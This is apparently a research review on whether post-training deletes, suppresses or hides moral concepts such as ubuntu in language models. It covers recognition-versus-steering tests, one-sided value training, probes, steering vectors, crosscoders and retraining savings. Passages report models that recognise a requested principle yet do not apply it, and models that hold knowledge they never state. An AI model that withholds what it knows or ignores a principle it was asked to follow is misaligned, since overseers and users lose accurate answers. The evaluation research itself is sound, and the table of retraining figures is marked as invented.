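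The study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many of the tasks, the prompt contains some of one person's survey answers and the model has to predict the next. Each tuned model used the best of three prompt formats.

Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those seven gains came from predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train these models on. On eight ordinary ability benchmarks, by contrast, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. A chat model can therefore pass these benchmarks and still be worse than its base model at following a particular person's way of judging.

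Results on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, suggest what goes wrong. Loss here is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the respondent's actual answer.

| Model | Loss, base | Loss, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.50 | 4.10 | 42.1% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 | 1.74 | 4.35 | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.57 | 1.76 | 41.6% | 39.4% |

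A loss of 1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of 22% for the actual answer, and a loss of 4.10 to less than 2%. Yet Gemma's top choice was right almost as often after tuning as before. When the tuned model was wrong, it must often have assigned almost no probability to the answer the person gave. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and how often it was right, rose from 0.015 to 0.223. These results suggest overconfidence more than missing knowledge.

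But accuracy counts only the top choice, so it would miss damage to the model's ranking of less likely answers, where a minority view would usually be. To check for that, the tester can divide the tuned model's raw scores by a single constant, chosen on separate data, to soften its probabilities. If the loss then falls to about the base model's level, overconfidence explains most of the rise in loss after tuning.

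Overconfidence can also hide the effect of worked examples. Suppose three ubuntu examples raise the chat model's use of the concept from 0.1% of answers to 2%. That is a twentyfold increase, but someone who read 50 answers would expect to see the concept only once. Comparing the likelihoods the model assigns to fixed ubuntu and budgeting answers would reveal the shift.

Sorensen and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they suggest that instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for examples to override, focus too much on tasks with one right answer, or overfit to particular benchmarks. Their remedy, also called Spectrum Tuning, trains a model on many varied sets of human answers and computes the loss only on those answers. When they applied it to base models, it lowered the loss in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons on new tasks.

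They also applied the remedy to instruction-tuned models. Those models' average multiple-choice loss fell from 2.62 with the standard version of the method to 1.08, below the base models' 1.19, so instruction tuning had not done permanent damage. But the remedy used 38,800 training sequences, enough to teach the skill afresh, so the recovery doesn't prove that the skill had survived instruction tuning.

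### Reasoning first, and why facts are an imperfect guide

Some failures disappear when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Calderon and colleagues measured this for facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. In models built for reasoning, written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and no more than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model find what it has already stored. It also helped most where recall was weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20 points for facts from the least visited pages and by 11 points for those from the most visited. The study didn't compare models before and after post-training, so it can't show whether post-training caused the recall failures.

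Researchers should run every prompt with reasoning switched on and off. If ubuntu appears only with reasoning, the concept may be stored but hard to recall. This inference is weaker for a moral concept than for a fact, because a model might assemble something like ubuntu from related ideas, whereas it can't work out from general principles where Oasis first played.

Mancoridis and colleagues explain that a concept consists of rules that apply to many cases, whereas a fact such as Abraham Lincoln's year of birth doesn't generalise to anything. One correct answer is good evidence that a model has stored a fact, but showing that the model has a concept takes many varied cases. The facts in the Wikipedia test also each have a single correct answer, while scholars disagree about what ubuntu requires.

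An omission also means different things in the two cases. A model asked where Oasis first played has failed to answer if it doesn't name the club. The Durban question has many acceptable answers, so a model that leaves out ubuntu may have failed to recall it, or may have recalled it and prioritized something else.

A moral concept also has no single original passage to prompt the model with. The nearest equivalent would be a text that reasons from ubuntu, such as a court ruling, cut off just before its conclusion. A model could complete a well-known ruling from memory and still be unable to apply the same reasoning to a question about a cousin's school fees.

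## Testing whether the model can still recognise the concept

Suppose the tester has named ubuntu, described it and given worked examples, but the chat model still offers the man in Durban a monthly budget. The model may no longer be able to recognise an ubuntu answer, or it may recognise one and still produce the budget. To find out, the tester changes only the task. The model sees the same description of ubuntu and the same question, along with two finished answers, and has to pick the answer that fits the description better.

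Dierking and colleagues, who designed this test, call the two kinds of failure "can't" and "won't". "Won't" describes only a pattern in the output, not a motive. In their version, the model chooses between the same two answers whether it is prompted to follow a principle or to recognise which answer matches it. A gap between the two scores therefore can't come from the difficulty of writing a good answer. It could if recognition were compared with free writing, since recognising a good answer is usually easier than writing one.

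| Recognises the concept | Uses it when asked | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The concept is available. If it is rare in default use, this is default suppression |
| Yes | No | "Won't": the model can identify the right answer, but something else determines the one it gives |
| No | No | "Can't", at least with these prompts: access loss, deletion or a concept the model never learned |
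| No | Yes | The recognition test is probably at fault, or the ability depends on the format |

A model that ignores the description and always picks the budget answer will still be right whenever the description favours budgeting, which could give it a score of 50%. Dierking and colleagues therefore test each question with a description favouring each side, and count the concept as recognised only if the model picks the matching answer both times. Under this rule, a model that always picks the same answer scores zero, and one that guesses separately each time scores about 25%. They also average over both orders of the options.

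A test for ubuntu needs some wrong answers that are harder to rule out. If the description mentions "sharing their lives with others" and only one answer contains the word "share", the model can pick that answer by matching words, without having the concept. The tester should also run the test with the name but no description, and should include wrong answers based on family loyalty or a calculation of welfare as well as on budgeting. An invented concept can again serve as the control.

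### Training a model towards one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to study what happens to a view when training favours its opposite. Their questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas based on Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture. Each dilemma offers two actions, one for each end of a dimension. For individualism, for example, one action prioritises personal choice and the other loyalty to the group.

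For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, for a total of twelve runs per setting. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. Each run used only about 220 to 250 multiple-choice questions. For testing, they held back every question about work and family, plus a third of those on other topics.

Under SFT, the default changed first. All three models chose the trained side on nearly every held-out question well before the end of the first pass through the data. Steerability and recognition then fell together. Before training, Llama-3.1 could follow either pole on request on 88% of the questions and recognise both on 76%. After three passes, it could follow both on 0.9% and recognise both on 11%, even though the prompt stated that any answer inconsistent with the requested principle was wrong. The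 results for work and family were almost the same, so the models had learned a general preference rather than just memorised answers.

Prompts could steer the models towards the untrained side for longer in prose than in multiple-choice questions. Near the end of training, Llama-3.1 picked the trained side on almost every multiple-choice question, whichever side the prompt requested. But when the researchers removed the options and asked it to argue for the untrained side in its own words, its answers still leaned that way. An AI judge gave them an average of 4.89 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. The average was 6.28 before training and 5.12 at the end. GPT-4.1 mini also remained easy to steer in prose for most of its training and became harder to steer only at the last two checkpoints.

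The DPO runs show that a one-sided default doesn't always bring a loss of steerability. With a strong penalty of 2 for moving away from the starting model, GPT-4.1 mini still chose the trained side almost every time by default, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80%. With a penalty of 0.05, both fell below 25%. The lower penalty is more realistic, although real preference data are rarely so one-sided.

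For RLHF, the researchers also varied how much the raters agreed. With the weakest penalty, the model chose the trained side by default on 92% of questions when the raters were unanimous, 93% when a quarter of the preferences went the other way, and 70% when 45% did. The reweighting formula predicts this majority effect.

The effect of RLHF on steerability is less clear. In multiple choice, steerability fell faster with weaker penalties, but the trained models put on average only 13% to 41% of their probability on the two answer letters, so those scores reflect a small part of what the models would have written. In prose, the final steering score was higher with the weakest penalty (5.38 at 0.001) than with a much stronger one (4.31 at 0.1). All the runs became harder to steer as training went on, but the prose results don't support a simple rule that a weaker penalty reduces steerability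 more.

### What a failed recognition test can hide

Llama-3.1's final recognition score of 11% is lower than guessing would produce. The model must have picked the same answer under both descriptions on most questions, probably because SFT had made it so strongly inclined to pick, say, the collectivist option that the description no longer affected its choice. Such a model would fail the recognition test even if it still understood individualism. The prose results also suggest that the model could still tell the two sides apart, because otherwise it could hardly have argued for the one it was asked to defend.

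Dierking and colleagues found that steering rarely succeeded on questions where recognition failed, and that only a small share of steering failures came from models refusing to follow a principle they recognised. But steering can work without recognition. Before training, Llama-3.1 could be steered to both poles on 88% of questions and recognised both on 76%, so steering must have worked on at least half of the questions where the model failed the recognition test.

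The gap was wider when the researchers repeated the SFT experiment with political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. The starting model could give both groups' answers on 46% of these questions but could recognise both on only 13%. After one-sided training, it could give both on 31% and recognise both on 33%.

A tester should therefore give the recognition test to the base model too, with a few examples to teach it the format. If the base model can use ubuntu on request but fails to recognise it, the test is too hard or badly worded, and a failure by the chat model is little evidence that it has lost the concept. The tester should also ask the chat model a question with no moral content, such as which of two answers is more formal. If it picks the budget answer there as well, it tends to choose that answer regardless of the question,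 and the test can't show whether it has lost ubuntu.

### Retraining recognition alone

Dierking and colleagues then used recognition questions to train the twelve Llama-3.1 models that SFT had made almost impossible to steer in multiple choice. The correct answers covered both poles, and the prompts contained no instruction to adopt either one. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability on held-out questions had both risen from near zero to over 90%, and they finished at 94% and 95% respectively.

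The models mostly kept their trained default, still choosing the trained side on an average of 90% of neutral questions, though the figure fell to 35% in the run trained towards short-term thinking. Steering also improved in prose, where the average score across both sides was 6.63, compared with 6.28 before any of the training. Making a model responsive to requests for a neglected view therefore need not change what other users get by default.

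Dierking and colleagues warn against reading too much into the recovery. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one task may have helped with the other. The two abilities fall and recover together, but this doesn't prove that the loss of one caused the loss of the other. Each setting also had only one training run, so the study can't show how much the results would vary between runs.

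On the political questions, recognition training raised recognition to 64% and steerability to 66%. Both are well above the starting model's scores, so some of the gain can't be recovery from the one-sided training. Part of the gain on cultural values may not be recovery either. To measure that part, the researchers would have needed to give the same training to a model that had never learned the opposing view.

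Even so, deletion is a poor explanation for what happened to the opposing values, because the models could still write arguments for them before the recognition training began. It also seems unlikely that a model could learn individualism or collectivism from scratch in a few hundred multiple-choice questions and then apply it to work and family, which the training didn't cover. If the recognition training mainly taught the models to use the description again, the values were already present before that training.

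In multiple choice, the models met the definition of access loss, since even a forceful prompt failed to recover the concept but brief retraining succeeded. In prose, prompts still recovered it, though less well. Default suppression can therefore become access loss as training continues, and this can happen in one format before another. Developers who can still prompt a model to use a concept after SFT shouldn't assume that they can after preference tuning.

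### From common values to rare concepts

Neither end of Hofstede's dimensions is a rare moral concept. A vast amount of English writing favours personal freedom, and plenty favours loyalty to one's group. The collectivist answers in CDEval also represent ubuntu poorly, because an answer can put the group's claims first without the good will that Metz's account requires. A model could recognise every collectivist answer and still confuse ubuntu with family loyalty.

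A rare concept might be more fragile. If a model learned ubuntu from comparatively few documents, the same amount of training against it might do more harm, and recovery might take longer. But the training in these experiments marked the opposing view as wrong on every question. Ordinary post-training is more likely to leave ubuntu out, which may weaken it less than training directly against it. We can't tell from the study which of these possibilities is right.

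Dierking and colleagues also point out that developers train real assistants on many goals and values at once, and that their own experiment isn't meant to describe such models. Mixed training could protect a concept, for instance by rewarding the model for following users' instructions. *CapTrack* (2026) measured what models of up to 80 billion parameters lose in more ordinary post-training. It found that the losses went beyond stored knowledge and were pronounced in default behaviour. Instruction tuning caused the largest changes. Preference tuning caused smaller ones and could restore some of the lost abilities, so a second stage of training doesn't always add to the damage from the first.

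Recognition training improves what the model does on request. To change what it does by default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer decides how often each side of a disagreement should appear across the model's answers. During training, one AI judge identifies the prompts where that disagreement matters and another rates the answers, and the model gets extra reward for answers that bring the overall mix closer to the target. In theory, any view included in the target keeps some share of the answers however strongly the rest of the training optimises for reward, although a large reward gap can still make that share very small.

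In two preliminary runs, the mix of views moved closer to its target on one dimension, but on another dimension the model learned to favour one side. The researchers did not test whether the method preserves steerability. Using the method for ubuntu would also require an AI judge that reliably identifies ubuntu, and someone would have to decide what share of answers about family money should draw on the concept.

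### When a study scores only unprompted answers

Without a recognition test, a large fall in a model's default use of a concept can look as if training has deleted the concept. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to which researchers had deliberately added a moral concern, compassion for animals, through extra training on 3,000 synthetic documents. They then fine-tuned one copy of this model on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 coding examples.

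On 30 English questions from the ANIMA test, the model scored 60.2% before this fine-tuning. The helpfulness version scored 35.7% and the coding version 65.2%. The drop is too large to be chance, but chance could explain the rise. Seawell and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training "actively erodes" the values the model had learned.

ANIMA mainly measures whether a model brings up animals' interests without being asked. In one question, a farmer asks how to manage several hundred wild horses on the land and mentions a cull. The helpfulness version covered costs and permits and scored zero. The coding version also suggested a cull, but it discussed humane methods, fertility control and relocation, and scored 100%. Nobody asked the helpfulness version to consider the horses' welfare, or to pick which of the two answers took it seriously. Its low score is therefore compatible with default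 suppression, access loss or deletion. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge that the values "may be suppressed rather than destroyed".

They also found that the harm spread to other languages, although all the fine-tuning data was in English. The score on non-English questions fell from 38.6% to 22.9%, which they take as a sign that training overwrote representations that the languages share. But a change in default behaviour can spread just as widely. In the experiments on cultural values, the trained default carried over to topics that the training had never covered, yet the model could still give the other side in prose.

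Scores from models that weren't trained on the animal documents provide a rough baseline. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, report that ordinary Llama 3.1 scored 10.2% on an earlier version of ANIMA, and 17% to 20% after general fine-tuning. The helpfulness version scored well above that, at 35.7%, so some of the added concern probably survived even in its default answers. When Seawell and colleagues used reinforcement learning for helpfulness instead, the score fell to 15.4%, but even a score this close to the baseline wouldn't establish that training had deleted the concept.

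General damage to the model may also explain part of the fall, because a model that has become worse at answering questions will score lower on compassion whatever has happened to its values. ANIMA includes control questions that check whether a model limits moral concern to things that could plausibly have feelings. The helpfulness version's score on these dropped from 56% to 22%, and two of 20 answers that the researchers inspected were incoherent.

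A model's score can also rise after training unrelated to the concept. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared a model trained on pro-animal documents with one trained on pro-animal questions and answers. The first initially scored 76.8% and the second 40.4%, but after instruction tuning on 5,000 examples that had nothing to do with animals, both scored about 52%. The first model's lead disappeared partly because the second improved by 11 points. Scores for unprompted answers evidently depend on how a model answers questions in general as well as on its moral concerns.

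Another study appears to show that training a model to follow one moral theory displaces the others. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on dilemmas where utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics don't all recommend the same action. After training for utilitarianism, the model's utilitarian score on 50 new dilemmas rose from 0.207 to 0.964, while its score for duty-based ethics fell from 0.207 to 0.014 and its score for virtue ethics fell from 0.586 to 0.022.

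Much of this fall follows from the scoring. An and Du convert the three scores into shares that add up to one, so a rise in one share must lower the others. Each dilemma also has only two actions, so a model that picks the utilitarian action goes against at least one of the other theories whenever the theories disagree. The test prompt doesn't mention any theory, so the result measures the model's default. To test recognition, a researcher would describe duty-based ethics to the model and ask which action it recommends. If the utilitarian model answered correctly, it would still have the theory, even though its own choices no longer reflect it.

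Finished assistants show a similar gap between recognising a moral idea and applying it. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species, such as praise for a soft new jacket made of pigskin. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% to be morally wrong. The researchers conclude that the problem is how the models evaluate such statements, not whether they understand them. They didn't ask the models to judge from the viewpoint of someone who rejects speciesism, so the 34% reflects only the models' default judgement. Many people would also call the jacket acceptable, so a model that agrees with them hasn't necessarily failed.

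Every statement in the set was speciesist, so a model that always gave that label would have scored 100%. The 86% is therefore limited evidence that the model can recognise speciesism. A recognition test for ubuntu should include questions where none of the answers expresses it, with "neither" as an option. Otherwise, a model that labels any warm remark about family as ubuntu would pass.

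## Looking for the concept inside the model

A chat model that neither uses ubuntu on request nor recognises it may still hold the concept in its weights. Someone who has the weights of both the chat model and its base model can check by recording each model's activations as it processes text. Outsiders can do this only with open models.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation, which carries information about that token and the text before it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. The internal tests look for a pattern in these numbers that correlates with the concept.

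### Computing a direction for ubuntu

The tester needs passages that express ubuntu and passages that express its near neighbours. For the Durban question, they could be answers of similar length:

- Ubuntu: "Your cousin's schooling is partly your own project, so agree with the family on what each of you can spare."
- Family loyalty: "Your cousin is your blood, and blood comes before any house, so pay the fees and don't count the cost."
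- Generosity: "You don't owe your cousin this money, but paying the fees would be a kind gift if you want to give it."

The tester writes the same three kinds of answer for many other dilemmas, runs both models on all of them and records the activation at the last token of each answer. At each layer, the tester then subtracts one average from another:

v = average activation for ubuntu − average activation for the near neighbours

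Researchers call v a direction because, if each activation is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, v is an arrow from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. To score a new passage, the tester scales v to length 1, multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the passage's activation, and adds up the results. If new ubuntu passages score higher than new passages about loyalty and generosity, the model represents the difference between them.

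The meaning of the direction v depends on which answers the tester uses as the contrast. If the tester compared ubuntu answers only with answers about budgets, v might stand for families, warmth or Africa. Computing separate directions against loyalty and against generosity would also help, since a model could distinguish ubuntu from one but not the other.

A direction based on a few dozen passages can be mostly noise. Suppose the true centres of the two groups are 5 units apart, and single activations scatter around their centre by 1 unit in each dimension, independently. With n passages in each group, the cosine similarity between the computed direction and the true one, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, is about

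5 / √(25 + 2 × 4,096/n)

This gives 0.24 for 20 passages per group and 0.62 for 200. Real activations don't scatter so evenly, so these figures are only a guide. Before comparing the base and chat models, the tester should compute the direction twice in one model, once from each half of the passages, to see how stable it is.

A similar method is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts a label, here "ubuntu" or "not ubuntu". A linear probe multiplies each of the activation's 4,096 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training chooses the weights that best separate the labelled examples.

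### Five moral foundations in seven pairs of models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, computed directions for the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used seven pairs of base and chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and computed each direction from about 200 short scenarios. The contrasts included breaches of ordinary social convention, so that a direction for care would not simply mark bad behaviour. They then used the directions to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. None of these posts had been used to compute the directions.

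In the base models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed a measurable separation, so pretraining alone had produced these distinctions. But some of the separations were small. At the lowest reported AUC, just above 0.55, a post expressing the foundation would outscore a comparison post only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also used the layer with the widest separation for each combination, which favours a positive result. Loyalty, the foundation closest to ubuntu, had the weakest separation, with a median of 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for authority.

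Post-training changed some of these patterns more than others. Separation grew by 0.35 for care in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five separations shrank by 0.09 to 0.34, from an average of 0.59. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, none changed by more than 0.14. Yu and colleagues measured each change at the layer where the base model had done best, so some of the decreases may only mean that the distinction had become clearer at a different layer. That choice of layer also makes a decrease more likely even without such a shift.

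To find out whether the models use these directions, Yu and colleagues steered them by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model was answering:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, and α sets the size and sign of the push. Answers to a questionnaire about moral foundations shifted roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 combinations. Chat versions of the Qwen models responded about a quarter to a half as strongly as their base versions, while the Llama and Mistral chat models responded more strongly than their base versions. The directions still moved the answers after post-training, but more or less strongly than before, depending on the model.

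For ubuntu, the tester would add the direction while the chat model answers the Durban question. An answer that only becomes warmer or mentions family more often is weak evidence, so the tester should also try a random direction of the same length and the directions for loyalty and generosity. The version with the richer uncle next door is a harder test. A single direction can hardly contain the reasoning that shifts the duty to the uncle, so if the steered model reaches that conclusion, most of the reasoning must have come from the chat model's weights.

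### Why a rare concept is harder to find

Results for five broad moral foundations provide little evidence about ubuntu, because English text contains many examples of care and authority. The model may represent a concept with far fewer examples in a form that these methods miss.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how the frequency of facts in training data, such as which instrument a musician plays, affects how models store them in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They tested whether one linear formula could approximate the model's computation for all the pairs in a relation. In OLMo-7B, such formulas worked reliably once the two halves of a pair had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times on average. The figure was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Some relations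 had good linear formulas at lower counts.

These thresholds come from a study of factual relations only, so we can't use them to estimate how many texts about ubuntu a model needs. But they show that a model may have learned something rare without storing it in the simple form that a direction or a linear probe detects.

Sparse features have a similar weakness. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the passages that activate it most. In Llama's chat model, Yu and colleagues found separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress within the broad foundation of care. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with the ten features closest to a foundation shifted the answers more than steering with the foundation's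 whole direction. A tester would look for a feature that is active on passages about ubuntu but not on passages about loyalty or generosity.

A general autoencoder may have no feature for a rare concept even if the model has the concept. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, cite earlier work that found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for the city's coffee shops or street intersections. The same work estimated that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens might take a billion features. Muhamed and colleagues instead specialised an existing autoencoder. They used about 9,200 tokens of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general collection, then trained the autoencoder further on the retrieved text. The new features covered more of the rare physics vocabulary than those of an autoencoder trained further on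 the whole collection.

The starting texts for ubuntu could be court rulings, essays and family letters. They should include some whose writers reason from ubuntu without using the word. Otherwise, the new feature may respond only to the word.

### Facts that stay in place and facts that stay hidden

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after post-training more directly, by locating where Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B store simple facts. They gave a model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one about Seattle. They copied the activation at one token and layer from the true statement into the model's processing of the false one, then measured how far the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true". They repeated this for every token and layer to map which activations affected the answer.

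The maps for the base and post-trained Llama models were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. However, the method ignores small changes because it sets the lower half of the scale to zero, and facts about famous cities are not rare. Du and colleagues also copied activations between the models. Those from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training had kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

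The direction that distinguishes true from false statements was similar before and after post-training, but the direction for refusing harmful requests was different, and the base model's refusal direction had limited effect in the chat model. So if an ubuntu probe trained on the base model fails on the chat model, the concept may still be there in a different direction, and the tester should train a new probe on the chat model to check.

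A model can also hold a fact that it never states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and defined a model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. The scores came either from the model's output probabilities or from a linear probe on its activations.

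The probe found more knowledge than the best output-based score in every comparison, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. For example, when asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 (BMW makes an engine called the B58). The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

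Gekhman and colleagues tested no base models, so their study doesn't show that post-training hides knowledge. In their best output-based method, they asked the model whether a given answer was true, and this accounts for Llama's small gap. A good recognition test may therefore reveal much of what a probe would find.

### Keeping the probe from learning the concept itself

A linear probe can learn to identify the ubuntu passages it was trained on even if the model has no concept of ubuntu. With 4,096 weights and a threshold, a probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 activations, provided they are affinely independent. A perfect score on 400 training passages is therefore not evidence that the model has the concept, and the probe has to be tested on passages that weren't in its training set.

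Even that score can mislead if all the ubuntu passages contain words such as "share" and "together". *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) addresses this problem in probes for how models interpret social situations. It leaves entire types of scenario out of the training data. For comparison, it also trains a probe on shuffled labels and a classifier on short strings of characters from the text, without the model's activations. An ubuntu probe could be trained without any dilemmas about money, then tested on the Durban question. If the probe scored 87% and the text classifier scored 85%, the activations would have added little.

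*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, describes a related measure called selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. It also recommends simple probes, because a complex one may learn to compute the property from other information in the activations.

Orveth, the invented view about repaying gifts to strangers, is a useful control here too. A probe could probably learn to identify orveth answers, since the activations encode the ordinary meanings of "repay" and "stranger". If the probe distinguishes orveth from similar views as well as it does ubuntu, its success with ubuntu shows only that the activations encode what the sentences mean.

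Gekhman and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the facts they test out of the probe's training data. The same approach could work for ubuntu. The tester would train the probe to predict whether an answer fits the moral view named in the prompt, using only other views, such as utilitarianism and duty-based ethics. The test prompt would then name ubuntu without describing it, and the probe would have to rank ubuntu answers above answers about loyalty and generosity. Because the probe's training examples would not include ubuntu, success would have to come mainly from what the model associates with the name.

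### Checking whether the model uses what the probe finds

An activation can contain information that later layers don't use. Barez and colleagues describe two tests for this. Both involve changing the activation and observing the output.

Amnesic probing removes the information. If w is the probe's direction, the tester replaces each activation h with

h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

which sets the component of h along w to zero. If the base model then stops using ubuntu but still writes well about loyalty, it had been relying on that component. If nothing changes, the model may not have been using it, or may have another copy elsewhere.

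Activation patching adds the information instead. The tester records the component along w while the chat model processes a prompt that elicits ubuntu, then inserts it while the model answers the plain Durban question. If the answer now uses ubuntu, adding that component is enough to make the model apply the concept. If no prompt elicits ubuntu from the chat model, the tester can take the component from the base model, but the transfer might fail only because the two models use different directions for the concept.

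Post-training can leave information in place while preventing its use. Du and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which DPO made a model less toxic by training it to bypass the internal vectors that promote toxic text, without removing them.

### When a shared feature seems to belong to one model

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models. It learns one shared list of features, but gives each feature one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If a feature's direction has length zero in one model, the feature appears to belong only to the other. An ubuntu feature found only in the base model would look like evidence of deletion.

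Early crosscoders often got this wrong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined 3,176 features that a crosscoder had labelled as unique to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Most turned out not to be specific to it. The cause was a training penalty for each feature equal to

f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where f is how active the feature is and the other terms are the lengths of its two directions. If a feature contributes only a little in the base model, shrinking d_base to zero can save more in penalty than it costs in accuracy. In other cases, the base model had the same concept, but the crosscoder had represented it with a different combination of features.

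The penalty applies equally to both models, so it could also produce the opposite error. If post-training only weakened the concept of ubuntu, the crosscoder might shrink d_chat to zero and make the concept look deleted. Minder and colleagues focused on features labelled as unique to the chat model, so it is unclear how often this happens.

Their first remedy is BatchTopK, a training method that drops the penalty on length and keeps only the most active features across a batch of texts. Their second, Latent Scaling, measures how strongly a suspect feature is present in each model's activations. To test an ubuntu feature that appears to have been deleted, a researcher would find the multiple of its base-model direction that best fits each model's activations, then divide the chat model's multiple by the base model's. A ratio near 1 would mean that the feature is equally present in both models.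 A ratio near 0 would be evidence that the feature was lost, although it could also mean that its direction had changed.

Over full responses, the part of the activations that even the improved crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference between Gemma's base and chat behaviour as its features did. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now becomes active on different text. An ubuntu feature that once responded to letters about school fees, but now responds only when the user names ubuntu, would be a sign of suppression.

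Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some features for each model from the start, because standard crosscoders favour shared ones. In tests on artificial data, their method found more of the features that were unique to one model, but usually produced more false positives. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is the worse mistake. False positives matter more for a claim of deletion, so an ubuntu feature that this method assigns only to the base model still needs the Latent Scaling check.

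### When the tests find nothing

A failed probe is weak evidence that the concept is gone. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that such a failure shows only that a linear probe can't read the property at the layer and token where the researcher looked. Small test sets also leave the probe's accuracy uncertain. A probe that labels 24 of 40 new passages correctly could have a true accuracy from about 45% to 74%.

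Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found abilities that decoders missed. Nadaf tested three pairs of base and chat models on 12 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms and past tenses. For each task, Nadaf computed a direction from the difference between activations with and without worked examples. Nadaf also applied each model's output layer to its intermediate activations to see whether the right answer was already readable there.

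In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the right answer was hardly ever readable at any layer. The opposite happened in only three. A more flexible, nonlinear probe found the answer in five of the ten cases, but no decoder Nadaf tried found it in the other five. Someone who relied on decoders alone might have concluded that the models lacked abilities they had. These were short word tasks, and moral reasoning spread over a whole answer could be even harder to locate.

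A null result counts for more if the same method succeeds elsewhere. The probe should find ubuntu in the base model using the same passages, and a comparably rare concept in the chat model using the same number of passages. If it does both but still fails to find ubuntu in the chat model, even when trained on that model's activations, post-training has probably changed how the model represents ubuntu. The concept could still be present in a nonlinear form or at a token the tester didn't examine, so the next test is whether brief retraining brings it back.

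## Retraining briefly to see how fast the concept returns

If the chat model still has the concept of ubuntu, it should learn to apply it faster than a similar model that never had it. The tester trains the chat model on a few dilemmas with answers that reason from ubuntu, then counts how often the model applies the concept to new dilemmas. Because a capable model can learn a new idea from a few examples, the tester gives the same training to a control, a similar model that never had the concept.

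The figures below are invented, and each row starts from fresh copies of both models.

| Training cases | Chat model applies ubuntu | Control applies ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 45% | 4% |
| 40 | 80% | 15% |
| 100 | 84% | 41% |
| 400 | 86% | 80% |

The chat model reaches 80% after 40 cases and the control after 400. Psychologists call the reduction in effort due to earlier learning "savings". Here the savings are 1 − 40/400, or 90%, which would be good evidence that the chat model had kept the concept. If the chat model had also needed about 400 cases, the savings would be close to zero, as they would be if post-training had deleted the concept.

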